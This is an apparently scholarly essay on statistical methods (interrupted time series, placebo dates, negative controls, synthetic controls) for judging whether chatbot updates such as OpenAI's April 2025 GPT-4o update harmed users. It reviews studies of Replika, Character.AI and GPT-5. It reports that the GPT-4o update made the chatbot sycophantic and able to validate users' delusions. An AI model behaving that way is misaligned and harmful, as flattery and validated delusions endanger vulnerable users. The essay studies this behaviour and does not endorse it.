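The Holt-Winters method forecasts by adding together running estimates of the level, the trend and the seasonal pattern, all of which give recent months more weight. An ARIMA model predicts each value from recent values and recent forecasting errors, usually after subtracting the previous month's figure and the figure for the same month a year earlier. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (2015) presents a Bayesian method that estimates the effect over time as a range of probable values and can also use other series that tracked the outcome before the event.

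All of these methods assume that the earlier pattern would have continued without the update. They can produce different estimates of that pattern, and researchers argued for years over what it was in the case of a Netflix series.

### 13 Reasons Why and suicide among boys

On 31 March 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl's suicide. Like the GPT-4o update, it reached a huge audience at once, and experts warned that it could harm vulnerable people. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) analysed monthly US suicides from 2013 to 2017. Among people aged 10 to 17, the rate in April 2017 was 28.9% higher than expected from the trend and season, with an interval of 9% to 53%. That month's rate was the highest for this age group in the five years. Adult rates did not change significantly.

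The researchers had expected girls to be affected most, since the main character is a girl. But they found a 35% rise among boys (12% to 64%) and a 15% rise among girls that could have been chance (−11% to 50%). This is weak evidence of a difference between the sexes, because the two intervals overlap so much that the gap between 35% and 15% could easily be chance too, and because there were few deaths among girls, about 36 a month before the release.

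Bridge and colleagues also used a Holt-Winters forecast to estimate that 195 additional young people died between April and December, with an interval of 168 to 222. That interval is far too narrow. It is what one would get by treating 195 as a direct count of deaths, but it is the difference between about 1,346 observed deaths and 1,151 forecast ones. Chance variation in the observed deaths alone gives a margin of about 72 either way, and the forecast has its own error. Of the 195 deaths, 137 came after April, so most of the estimate depends on the forecast being accurate many months ahead.

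Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, made three objections. First, a story about a girl should have affected girls more than boys. Second, the boys' suicide rate was as far above the trend in March, before the release, as in April. Third, suicide among young men had been rising steeply for years, including by 20% between 2016 and 2017 at ages 15 to 19, but the Holt-Winters forecast for 2017 was nearly flat. When Romer allowed for a curved trend, the boys' excess in April remained, but there was no significant excess over the three months after the release.

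In a *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge and colleagues replied that both of their models had included trend and season, and that Romer had reproduced the April rise. They pointed out that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, and that Netflix had shown trailers throughout March. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that Holt-Winters projects a straight line and so lags when the trend curves. On the trailers, Romer noted that Google searches about suicide had not noticeably increased before 6 April, and that discussion of the show on Twitter increased sharply only in April.

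Romer's argument about March is more convincing. It seems unlikely that trailers caused as many deaths as the series itself without a detectable change in searches. Bridge and colleagues counted March as before the release, counted it as after, and left it out, with consistent results. But if something else began raising suicides in March, all three analyses would still show a high April.

The argument about the trend is more evenly balanced. Romer fitted the curve to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the show had a lasting effect, those nine months would have bent the curve upwards, and the fitted trend would have included part of the effect.

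The original study's check on homicides does not establish whether the show caused the rise in suicides either. Bridge and colleagues reasoned that the show could not have affected homicide, so a rise in both suicide and homicide would point to some other cause. Homicides of 10- to 17-year-olds were 1% above expectation, but the interval ran from −18% to 24%. The check makes a broad rise in violent deaths less likely, but it cannot detect another cause that affects only suicide. Both sides found that unusually many boys died by suicide in April 2017, but the monthly figures do not show that the show was the reason.

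### 13 Reasons Why and emergency visits among girls

Girls harm themselves far more often than they die by suicide, so hospital visits offer a much larger sample than deaths. *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm* (Felton, 2023) used a national survey of US emergency departments that began in 2006. In March 2017, girls aged 10 to 19 made an estimated 9,450 visits for self-harm. Such visits usually decline from March to April, and an ARIMA model predicted 9,163 for April. The actual figure was 10,460, which was 1,297 visits (14%) above the prediction, with an interval of 634 to 1,965 for the difference.

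Felton measured how wrong the model tended to be by using it to forecast each of 61 earlier months from the data before that month. The errors averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of about 418 visits. The gap in April 2017 was three times that standard deviation and larger than any of the 61 earlier errors. The model's 95% intervals were somewhat too narrow, as seven of the 61 months fell outside them instead of the expected three or so. One of the seven was August 2014, when the actor Robin Williams died by suicide, so that miss may reflect a real effect.

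Other checks dealt with particular rival explanations:

- **A trend that was already rising.** Visits returned to the forecast level in June and July. A long-term trend would not be expected to stop after two months.
- **Something that affected everyone.** Visits by boys and by men and women aged 40 to 65 stayed close to their forecasts.
- **The trailers.** Moving the end of the training data back as far as October 2016 barely altered the forecasts for April and May.
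- **Doctors recording accidents as self-harm.** If they had, recorded accidents should have fallen. Accidental poisonings stayed level with 2016, and accidental injuries of the kind shown in the series rose.

Visits involving the method shown in the series also made up an unusually large share of the total in April and May. The weakest result came from comparing April's change among girls with the change among boys and older adults. The gap was near the 95th percentile of earlier months, so one that large appears by chance about once in 20 months. Felton also acknowledges that some of the rise could come from girls who would have hurt themselves anyway but became more willing to seek help.

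Taken together, the checks make it likely that the series increased self-harm visits among girls. They do not rescue the finding about boys' deaths, since boys' visits did not rise. (Fatal visits are typically less than 1% of the total, so these data could not have confirmed that finding anyway.)

### Oregon's insurance lottery

Checks like Felton's are necessary because the design can fail badly. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery among low-income adults for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, so comparing winners with losers gives a randomised estimate of insurance's effects. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), cited by Felton, applied an interrupted time series to data from the same lottery and got large, statistically significant effects with the wrong sign.

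People often seek insurance when they are ill. Suppose, for example, that the winners' emergency visits rise by 1 a month and reach 14 per 100 people just before the draw. The trend predicts 15 for the next month. Most of these people would have recovered anyway, and without insurance their visits would have dropped to 11. With insurance, they make 12. The lottery would correctly show that insurance added 1 visit per 100 people, but the time series would incorrectly show that it prevented 3.

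A study of people who had recently started using a chatbot heavily could go wrong in the same way, because many may have turned to it during a bad period that was about to end. Data on a whole population are safer, since nobody joins the population because of a crisis. The design has also performed better when researchers added a comparison series that the event did not affect. Schaffer and colleagues cite evidence that such studies often agree with randomised trials.

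### An update that was live for four days

Felton's figures give a rough idea of how large an effect the April 2025 update would need to have had to show up in monthly data. With about 9,163 expected visits a month, girls would make about 1,220 in four days. The forecast's typical error was 418 visits, so an effect would have to reach about 840 to stand out. Visits among all girls would have to be nearly 70% higher than expected during those four days. If a quarter of girls used ChatGPT and only they were affected, their visits would have to almost quadruple.

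Daily data are far more sensitive. In four days with 1,220 expected visits, chance typically moves the total by about 35, so a rise of 6% could be detectable. Real counts vary more than this. Felton's monthly errors were more than four times what chance alone would produce, partly because the survey covers only a sample of hospitals. If daily counts varied as much relative to chance, the smallest detectable rise would be about 25%. Weekly data would be worse than daily, because the update began on a Thursday and OpenAI started to withdraw it the following Monday, so its effects would be split between two calendar weeks.

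Weekends are a serious problem in daily data because any weekly pattern in self-harm could look like an effect of the update or conceal one. The review *Time of self-harm presentations to hospital emergency departments* describes a Dublin children's hospital where mental health cases peaked midweek and were lowest at weekends. There, the usual weekend dip could have hidden a small increase caused by the update. Researchers should compare those four days with other Fridays to Mondays, and allow for Easter, which fell on the Sunday before the release.

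### Withdrawal as a second test

When a company withdraws an update, researchers have a second date to test. If the new version was hurting people, harm should rise after its release and fall after its withdrawal. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list studying both introduction and withdrawal as a way to strengthen the design, because any other cause would also have to start and stop at the right times.

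In the regression, X becomes the share of users who have the update. It is 0 on 23 April, 1 on 26 and 27 April, and 0 again by the end of the month. Outsiders would have to guess its values during the rollout and rollback, because OpenAI gave only the dates on which each began and ended. Late on 27 April, OpenAI also changed the system prompt to reduce much of the sycophancy at once. If sycophancy caused the harm, the harm should have started to fall on Monday 28 April, before most users had the old model back.

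Publicity probably continued after OpenAI withdrew the update, because the withdrawal was news and OpenAI published its long explanation on 2 May. It would be hard to attribute a fall in hospital visits at the end of April to the coverage, since people were still reading about the update then.

The test works well only when harm follows quickly. In the example below, users normally have 1,000 crises a day, and each day of a four-day update causes 100 more. Those extra crises either all happen the same day or are spread evenly over 40 days.

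| Extra crises | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 5 (update withdrawn) | Day 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Spread over 40 days | 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 400 |

The update causes equal harm in both cases. With immediate harm, crises jump by 10% and drop back when the company withdraws the update. With delayed harm, the increase never exceeds 1%, much smaller than the random daily variation of about 32 crises, and the number of crises doesn't fall on day 5. The chatbot cases that Chung and colleagues reviewed suggest that both patterns occur.

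Harm can also persist after an update is rolled back. Someone who became delusional in April may still have been delusional in June, so a count of people currently ill would not drop at the rollback. Counting new cases avoids this problem. Similarly, Schaffer and colleagues found that negative media coverage of statins, which are cholesterol drugs, caused a temporary rise in patients stopping treatment but a lasting fall in the number of prescriptions filled.

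A fall in the outcome when the update is rolled back is therefore good evidence that the update did harm, but the absence of a fall is only weak evidence that it didn't. A fall can still mislead if the outcome itself prompted the rollback, because companies tend to act when complaints peak, and complaints would often decline after that anyway. This is less of a concern for hospital visits, which played no part in OpenAI's decision.

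### Placebo dates

A placebo date is one on which the update could not have had an effect. Felton's 61 forecasts for earlier months use placebo dates. For the GPT-4o update, a researcher could run the same analysis on 99 earlier Friday-to-Monday periods and see where the estimate for the actual update ranks among all 100. If the update had no effect and its dates were otherwise ordinary, its estimate would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest.

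When choosing placebo dates, the researcher would have to leave out periods near other changes to ChatGPT, such as the GPT-4o update of 27 March, because those changes could have effects of their own. Placebo dates show how often the method finds an effect where there is none, but they cannot show whether something else happened on the weekend of the update.

### Negative-control outcomes

A negative-control outcome, such as homicide in the study by Bridge and colleagues, can help with that problem. It must be unaffected by the update and, according to *Negative controls and how to use them*, open to the same bias as the outcome of interest. Researchers should also decide beforehand which bias they are looking for and which way it would push the results.

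For hospital visits, appendicitis would be a reasonable control outcome if the worry is that more hospitals had begun sending in data. It would be useless for detecting the effect of publicity, because news about sycophancy wouldn't change how many people go to hospital with appendicitis.

An analysis of complaints needs a control that publicity also affects. One option is complaints about harms that began before the update, say in January or February 2025. The April version could not have caused those harms, but press coverage could prompt people to report them. If complaints about harms that began in January tripled in May, publicity could explain a tripling of complaints about harms that began in late April.

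A normal result for the negative control outcome does not prove that the main estimate is sound. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* warns that two biases can cancel out in the control outcome and make it look normal. An abnormal result is also ambiguous, because it may come from a problem that affects only the control.

### Sorting events by when they began

Complaints about the same weekend may arrive over many months, so a series arranged by report date mostly reflects news coverage. Researchers should arrange events by the date the trouble began. Suppose that by the end of the year a company has received complaints about crises that began in three Friday-to-Monday periods: 40 for 11–14 April, 60 for 25–28 April and 42 for 9–12 May. General publicity about chatbots should raise all three counts by similar proportions, so the excess of about 20 in the middle period needs another explanation.

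One such explanation is that people who had read about the update traced their troubles back to it, as some Levothyrox patients may have done with the new tablets. Dates written down at the time are therefore preferable here too. The analyst also has to wait long enough for complaints to arrive. At the end of May, people whose crises began in April have had longer to complain than those whose crises began in May, and this alone can make harm seem to fall after a rollback.

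### Why news volume is a treacherous control

When harm generates news, adding the daily number of news stories to the regression can remove a real effect of the update from the estimate. Suppose journalists write one additional story for every two additional crises, and the stories cause neither crises nor reports. In past data, each additional story goes with two additional crises, so the regression's coefficient for stories is 2. If an update then causes 20 more crises a day, which lead to 10 more stories, the regression attributes 10 × 2 = 20 crises to the news and none to the update.

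*Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions for competing products* (2020), a study of supermarket sales, states that a control series must be one the event did not change; otherwise it is a second outcome. To predict what sales would have been without a price cut, the researchers therefore used the price from before the cut instead of the actual price afterwards. They suggest testing whether a proposed control series shifts at the date of the event. News about ChatGPT would fail that test for April 2025.

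The same mistake was possible with *13 Reasons Why*. Social media posts about the series peaked in April 2017 and had mostly faded by June. The additional self-harm visits followed a similar pattern. Felton notes that the posts may have spread the effect to girls who never watched the series. An analyst who subtracted the posts' influence could therefore have removed part of the harm the release caused.

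Adjusting for news is easier to defend when the outcome is complaints and the stories did not arise from injuries. The first coverage of the GPT-4o update was mostly about absurd examples of flattery, whereas later coverage described people who had gone to hospital or died. News volume is therefore a safer control for late April than for the summer. But the late April stories appeared at almost the same time as the update, so an analyst would have to estimate how strongly news affects complaints from other months and assume that the relationship was the same in late April.

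With an outcome such as hospital admissions, it is usually better not to adjust for news coverage. If only complaints are available, the researcher can report the estimate with and without the adjustment. Where publicity inflates complaints and harm also generates news, the adjusted estimate is likely to be too low and the unadjusted estimate too high.

### The data required

To study a brief update this way, researchers need:

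- **Daily counts of the outcome**, by the date on which each event began, for at least a year before the update and preferably several. Schaffer and colleagues say that the often-quoted minimum of 50 time points has no empirical basis, and that noisier series need more.
- **The hours at which the rollout, any patches and the rollback began and ended**, with the share of users on each version. Late Sunday night in California is already Monday in Europe, so dates alone can put a change on the wrong day.
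- **The number of active users each day**, to turn counts into rates.
- **A calendar of other events**, including holidays, other product releases, widely reported deaths and changes in how hospitals record cases.
- **At least one negative-control outcome** from the same source over the same period.

Health services already hold some of these data. *Mental Health Presentations Across Health Care Settings* used daily figures for ambulance calls and emergency visits in England to study the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and found that calls about overdoses were 29% below the expected number when lockdown began. Its graphs show seven-day averages, which suit a change that lasts for months. In a seven-day average, a 14% rise over four days would appear as a rise of at most 8%, spread over ten days. A study of the April update would therefore need the daily counts.

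## What before-and-after studies of chatbot changes have found

Most published before-and-after studies of chatbot changes use public posts, which carry exact dates and cost little to collect. But posts, like complaints, only capture experiences that someone thought worth writing about, and the people who write after an update may differ from those who wrote before it.

### Replika and the rush to post

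In February 2023, the companion app Replika stopped engaging in erotic roleplay. De Freitas and colleagues collected the archived posts from that January and February in every subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit) with "replika" in its name. They searched the 12,793 posts for phrases from a mental health dictionary, such as "PTSD", "I want to die" and "I feel alone". The phrases appeared in 4 of the 3,072 posts before 3 February (0.13%) and in 63 of the 9,721 posts from that date on (0.65%).

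| | 1 January–2 February | 3–28 February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 | × 4 |
| Share of posts with a mental health phrase | 0.13% | 0.65% | × 5 |
| Posts per day with a mental health phrase | 0.12 | 2.4 | × 20 |

The daily number of such posts rose 20-fold, but overall posting rose fourfold, so their share of all posts rose fivefold. The share is the better measure. Its baseline is based on only four such posts, so allowing for chance, the true increase in the share could be anywhere from about twofold to 14-fold.

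Even a clear rise in the share would not show that more people were unwell. Suppose a forum has 10,000 readers, of whom 100 are depressed throughout. On an ordinary day, 1% of each group posts once, so one of the 100 posts comes from a depressed reader. Then the company removes a popular feature. The depressed readers relied on it most, so 20% of them post, compared with 4% of the others. The forum now gets 416 posts, 20 of them (4.8%) from depressed readers. Nobody's health has changed, but posting has quadrupled and the share of posts from depressed readers has risen almost fivefold, much as on the Replika forums.

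Replika's users also had reasons to describe their distress in public, since many wanted the feature restored or their money back. The share of posts containing the word "refund" rose more than 30-fold. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, which may have prompted other users to mention suicide.

The timing makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the removal. De Freitas and colleagues divide the posts at 3 February, the day of the Italian order that led to the removal. The later posts therefore combine the effects of the removal, news of the order and any fear that the app would close.

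To check whether the reaction was unusual, the researchers used a language model to classify posts as positive, negative or neutral. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023. It fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022, and by 4 points around a June 2023 update called Ask Replika. A seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is therefore unlikely to explain the rise. Publicity still could, since neither comparison period included a regulator's order or a similar uproar. The figures also include negative posts of every kind, such as angry requests for refunds.

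The best evidence that the removal itself distressed people is what they wrote in their posts. The researchers read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression, drawn from a wider selection than the 67 posts the dictionary had matched. Of these, 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, and 32 of those attributed the struggles to changes in the user's Replika. People can be wrong about why they feel bad, but a companion that suddenly rejects its user is a plausible cause of immediate distress. The removal very probably upset some users badly, but the posts can't show how many, or whether anyone became ill. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can't establish causation.

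In one experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined that the company had just updated their app, and each read about a randomly assigned update. Mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale when the imagined companion had turned cold and 8 when it had not changed. If users could switch back to the old companion, the average for the cold one was 39. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 for an unchanged companion and 40 for one that had become able to love hundreds of other users at once.

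Random assignment rules out publicity and composition shift as explanations for these differences. But the participants were predicting how they would feel, and mourning is not a mental illness. Mourning averaged 21 even for a companion that had only become better at conversation, which suggests that some people will report a little grief about almost any change when asked.

Surveys of real users have a different weakness, since other people's reactions to a change can influence their answers. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey from the same series of studies, conducted soon after the removal. Users who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. De Freitas and colleagues note that their survey coincided with the most negative discussion in the history of the Replika forums. Users who had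 spent days reading about other people's heartbreak might have answered differently if they had noticed the change on their own.

### Thirty disruptions, many of them chosen for their backlash

We can't tell from one event what updates usually do. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 "disruptions" on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They define a disruption as a change by a company that interrupts people's relationships with an AI companion, from a new message limit to a complete shutdown. They analysed the 19 events that had a clear start date and enough Reddit discussion, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after.

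To recognise distressed language, the researchers used classifiers from earlier studies, programs that had learned from posts on forums such as r/anxiety and r/SuicideWatch. For each outcome, such as anxiety, they calculated the daily share of posts that the classifier flagged. They then fitted an extended version of segmented regression to all the events together:

outcome for event i on day t = baselineᵢ + βᵢt + controls + (θᵢ + ψᵢt, from day 0 onwards)

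Here βᵢ is the earlier trend, θᵢ the immediate jump and ψᵢ the change in slope. The controls are the same measure on three forums that the event should not have affected: r/movies, r/mentalhealth and r/alexa. If anxious language also rose on those forums that day, the model could attribute part of the increase to something broader than the disruption.

The Bayesian hierarchical model treats the jumps at different events as varying around a common average. It pulls the estimate for an event with noisy data towards the average for similar events, but relies mostly on the event's own data when they are plentiful.

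| Language in posts | Average change in odds when a disruption began | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

These are modest changes. If the classifier had flagged 2% of posts as suicidal before an event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The interval for suicidal expression includes zero, but Do and colleagues still count the increase as a finding because they limited the expected share of results with the wrong sign to 5%, instead of requiring each interval to exclude zero. They found no clear average change in depression or loneliness. Stress fell back by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, a rate that would have erased the increase in about two weeks.

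The control forums can account for a week when mood worsened across the internet, but not for publicity about the disruption, which could bring upset users of one app to its forum while contented users stay away. And if people who had lost a companion also wrote about it on a control forum such as r/mentalhealth, the adjustment would remove part of the real effect.

Classifier errors may matter even more. The classifiers were around 90% accurate in earlier tests. Suppose 1% of posts express suicidal thoughts, and the classifier misjudges 10% of those posts and 10% of the rest. It would correctly flag 0.9% of all posts and wrongly flag 9.9%, so about 11 of every 12 flagged posts would be mistakes. Users protesting that a company has "killed" their companion might then raise the measured rate without having any suicidal thoughts. To check for this, someone would have to read a sample of flagged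 posts from before and after the events.

The researchers also selected many events by a criterion close to the outcome. They required a documented negative reaction for any disruption that didn't shut down a platform or cut off access to a companion, because they wanted to leave out routine updates that made no difference to anyone. But suppose 100 updates have no effect, and by chance distress on the forum rises by 10% after half of them and falls by 10% after the other half. If journalists write about a backlash only when distress on the forum rises, a study of documented backlashes will include only the rises and find an average increase of 10%.

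Some backlashes follow updates that really did upset people, so selecting events by the reaction to them does not invalidate the whole result. But the averages describe disruptions that had already gone badly, and a company planning its next update cannot assume they apply. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their list may contain too many visible controversies and recommend that future studies choose events without looking at the reaction.

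The study gives no separate estimate for the four events in which a company changed the underlying model, including the April 2025 GPT-4o update. An indirect answer is possible because the study compares disruptions that took away something a relationship depended on, such as a model or a feature, with disruptions that did not. The study puts three of the four model changes, including the GPT-4o update, in the second group.

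The jump in the log-odds of suicidal expression was 0.376 higher for disruptions that took something away than for other disruptions, and it averaged 0.109 across all events. If 22 of every 30 analysed events took something away, as in the full list, the implied jump for the others is 0.109 − (22/30 × 0.376) = −0.167, a 15% fall in the odds.

The estimate has a wide margin of error and also covers app-store removals and limits on chat history, so it is not evidence that the flattering update protected anyone. The study also does not support the idea that the April update increased distress, but it was poorly suited to finding such an effect. Its statistical model allows one start date per event and has no term for a rollback, and users had the old version back for most of the 14 days after the April release began.

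### Starting from release dates

Researchers can avoid studying only the updates that drew a backlash by taking update dates from a company's release notes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve major OpenAI releases. It analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT subreddit, from December 2022 to November 2025. A program grouped the posts into topics without preset categories, and a language model then labelled each post.

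For each topic, the researchers fitted connected straight lines to the share of posts over time, allowing the slope to change only on release dates. They repeated this on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept the slope changes that appeared in at least half. The shares of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy and about attachment or companionship both began to rise on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. That was almost a year before the sycophantic update, so publicity about the update cannot explain the start of the rise.

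The method could place a bend only on a release date, so a bend at GPT-4o's release doesn't show exactly when the change began. There were twelve releases in three years, or one every three months on average. If emotional posts had started to rise in early June 2024 for some unrelated reason, the method would probably still have put the bend at GPT-4o's release on 13 May. OpenAI had also introduced ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024, which could plausibly make people more attached to the chatbot.

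Another possibility is composition shift, a change in who was posting. The posts came from 89,346 users, who averaged about 1.5 posts each, so most people posting in 2025 had not posted in 2023. Dai and colleagues add that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated.

They also argue that users tend to post about whatever is new or stirs strong feelings at the time. Posts about programming declined over the three years, probably because using ChatGPT for code had become routine or because the discussion had moved to specialised forums. A topic's share of posts is therefore a poor measure of how many people do what the posts describe.

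Posts about emotional use rose, which is some evidence that the use itself increased. If people had been posting mainly because it was novel, the posts should have declined as the novelty wore off. But people may instead have become less embarrassed to admit that they confided in a chatbot.

Early in the paper, Dai and colleagues write that the growth in emotional engagement "appears to be driven in large part by the GPT-4o model". In footnotes, they say they are not making a formal causal claim, because several related releases came close together and they did not run the additional checks that a full interrupted time series would need. The footnotes describe the strength of the evidence more accurately. The study also measured emotional engagement rather than harm. Among posts about emotional support that did not also concern companionship, 20% told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive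 impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

The researchers also built a monitor, PuLSE, to find out how early someone could have noticed the change. It compares a topic's prominence in new posts with its past prominence. Daily checks would normally produce false alarms, so PuLSE uses tests that keep the chance of ever raising one below a chosen limit, however long they run. On the archived posts, it detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

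Dai and colleagues already knew which topics would matter, while an analyst in 2024 would have had to pick them out from dozens of others. An alert would also have shown only that people were writing more about their feelings for ChatGPT. But it would have given OpenAI a reason to start searching conversations for signs of distress, which the company was not yet doing in spring 2025.

### Shock versions of Character.AI

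Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, compared successive versions of the Character.AI app instead of a few major releases. They collected 210,840 Google Play reviews from May 2023 to September 2025, each with a rating from one to five stars and the app version current at the time. They called a version a "shock" if its average rating was more than 0.3 stars above or below the previous version's.

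The researchers chose 0.3 partly because it was roughly the average size of the change from one version to the next, so a shock is a change of above-average size. Such changes are bound to be common. If all the changes were due to chance and followed a bell curve, about 42% of versions would count as shocks. The researchers also report that ratings repeatedly rose and fell. Chance would produce that pattern too, because an unusually low average tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

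The fewer reviews a version has, the more its average rating varies by chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 stars, the averages for two versions with 36 reviews each will typically differ by 0.3 stars even if users like them equally. With 3,600 reviews each, the typical difference is 0.03 stars. A threshold that depended on the number of reviews would separate real changes from noise much better.

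The app's version number is also a weak measure of exposure to a model change. Character.AI's models run on the company's servers, so the company can change how its characters talk without releasing a new app version, or release a new version without changing the characters. Some negative reviews complained about content filters and worse conversations, but many were about problems unrelated to the model, such as advertisements, failed logins and crashes.

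Munira and Manikonda measured the ratings and wording of reviews, although the paper's subtitle refers to mental health impacts. Negative reviews of shock versions contained only slightly more angry and sad language than negative reviews of other versions. A search for the word "mental" found reviews warning about addiction and the risk to teenagers. These reviews concern harm from using the app, which this literature rarely covers, but the researchers did not connect them to particular versions. They did not follow individual users, and they acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of a new version from other influences on reviews.

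### GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on r/ChatGPT from the following week, around five times the usual rate. Of these, 1,332 complained about GPT-5, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations, and at least 406 of the complaints (30.5%) involved emotional support or attachment. An OpenAI study had found that about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship and social or emotional issues.

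Dai and colleagues see this gap as some evidence of how strongly the change affected these users. That interpretation is reasonable, but we would also expect the gap if people post mainly when they are upset. A user whose spreadsheet formulas still worked on 8 August had little reason to write about it.

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied the same event on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum with more than 75,000 members about romantic relationships with AI. They ran an interrupted time series analysis on 41,867 posts and comments, with 7 August as the event date, to test for changes in the emotional tone of each day's posts and the share devoted to each topic. They designed the study after seeing the backlash, so they again chose the event because of the reaction to it.

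A change in tone between the two periods could also come partly from how they sampled posts. Reddit returns at most 1,000 posts per query, so they took the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, then added other posts by the same users. They collected the data between October and December 2025, so the newest posts would all have come from after GPT-5's launch. The earlier period therefore relies more on high-scoring posts, while the later one includes more everyday posts.

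The team also interviewed 13 people with AI companions and surveyed 43. Participants felt that changes by AI companies disrupted their relationships more than public opinion, their social circles or the norms of their online communities did. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the survey generalises, and people who agree to an hour-long interview about an AI partner are probably more committed than most.

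*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covered a much shorter period, using 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, nearly all from X. Expressions of attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito stopped after 48 hours because OpenAI kept changing GPT-5 without documenting it, so a longer study would have mixed reactions to several versions. The study can't measure a change, however, because it has no posts from before the launch. Naito also searched for terms such as "4o", which people who missed the old model were especially likely to use.

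Naito's worry about undocumented changes is legitimate, but a longer study, covering several weeks, can still estimate the combined effect of the launch and later adjustments, which is what users experienced. It can't attribute the result to one fixed version of GPT-5.

### Losing a model and being harmed by one

Most of this evidence concerns people who lost a chatbot they valued. Of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues compiled, 26 withdrew or restricted something. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, report that users describe grief comparable to losing a person when updates, safety measures or shutdowns end their companions. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes another study in which some users responded to personality updates with grief.

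Some researchers have studied harm from chatbots while people are using them, but they seldom compare versions. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) covers one such study. Do and colleagues, four of whom worked on the study, say it found increases in several kinds of distressed language among people who use AI companions, along with benefits such as emotional validation. This result is about companion use in general, so it can't establish whether one version was more dangerous than another.

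Public posts are much better suited to detecting users' distress at losing a model than to detecting harm from a model in use. A removal affects many people on a known date, they realise what has happened, and complaining may get the model back. Someone being drawn into a delusion by a chatbot may not notice anything wrong. They might write excitedly that ChatGPT has become conscious, and a sentiment-analysis program could classify the post as positive. If they end up in hospital, they may never post about it.

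Studies that measure harm by the distress in users' posts could rank models in the wrong order. Many users posted about their grief when GPT-5 arrived, although it was less likely than GPT-4o to validate delusions. A company that judged its updates by distress on its forums would have had a reason to keep GPT-4o, the riskier model.

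## Synthetic controls and other comparison groups

A study that uses only one product's history can't separate the effect of an update from the effects of anything else that happened in the same week. A comparison group can help if it went through that week without the update, but no other chatbot or country is a close match for ChatGPT and its users. The synthetic control method addresses this by combining several imperfect comparisons into one weighted average. Each unaffected unit in the average is a donor, and together these units make up the donor pool.

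### Building the comparison

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates the method by estimating how German reunification in 1990 affected West German incomes. In the 1980s, West Germany's output per person averaged $15,809 a year, compared with $13,669 across 16 other industrialised countries. A weighted average of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%) was much closer, at $15,802, and had tracked West Germany closely since 1960. After reunification, West Germany's output per person fell below this weighted average, and the gap is the estimated effect.

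The method has three steps:

1. Choose donors that resemble the affected unit and that the event did not touch.
2. Find the weights w that make the weighted average of the donors as close as possible to the affected unit before the event. In the simplest version, this means minimising the sum over all earlier periods of (Y₁ − w₂Y₂ − w₃Y₃ − …)², where Y₁ is the affected unit's outcome and Y₂, Y₃ and so on are the donors'. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to one.
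3. Apply the same weights to the donors' outcomes after the event. The effect in each period is the affected unit's outcome minus this weighted average.

Here is an invented example, in which a company updates its chatbot on 1 May and three rival chatbots serve as donors.

| Crises per million users | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated chatbot | 14 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 27 |
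| Rival A | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Rival B | 20 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Rival C | 36 | 40 | 37 | 35 | 30 |
| Synthetic control (60% A, 40% B) | 14 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 22 |

A mix of 60% A and 40% B matches the updated chatbot's figures exactly in each of the first four months, so C gets no weight. An equal mix of A and B would miss them by 0.5 to 1.5 each month. In May the 60/40 mix predicts 22 crises per million, and the updated chatbot had 27, so the estimated effect is 5. Subtracting the change in the three rivals' plain average from the updated chatbot's own change since April would have given 8. That average was 25 in both months because C's decline offset A's rise.

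The limits on the weights keep the prediction within the range of the donors. An ordinary regression has no such limits, and in the German example it gives Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain negative weights, so faster growth in Greece would lower the prediction for West Germany. But a synthetic control can't match a unit outside that range. If the updated chatbot had 45 crises per million and no rival had more than 40, no weighted average of the rivals could reach 45. Abadie advises against using the method when the fit is poor.

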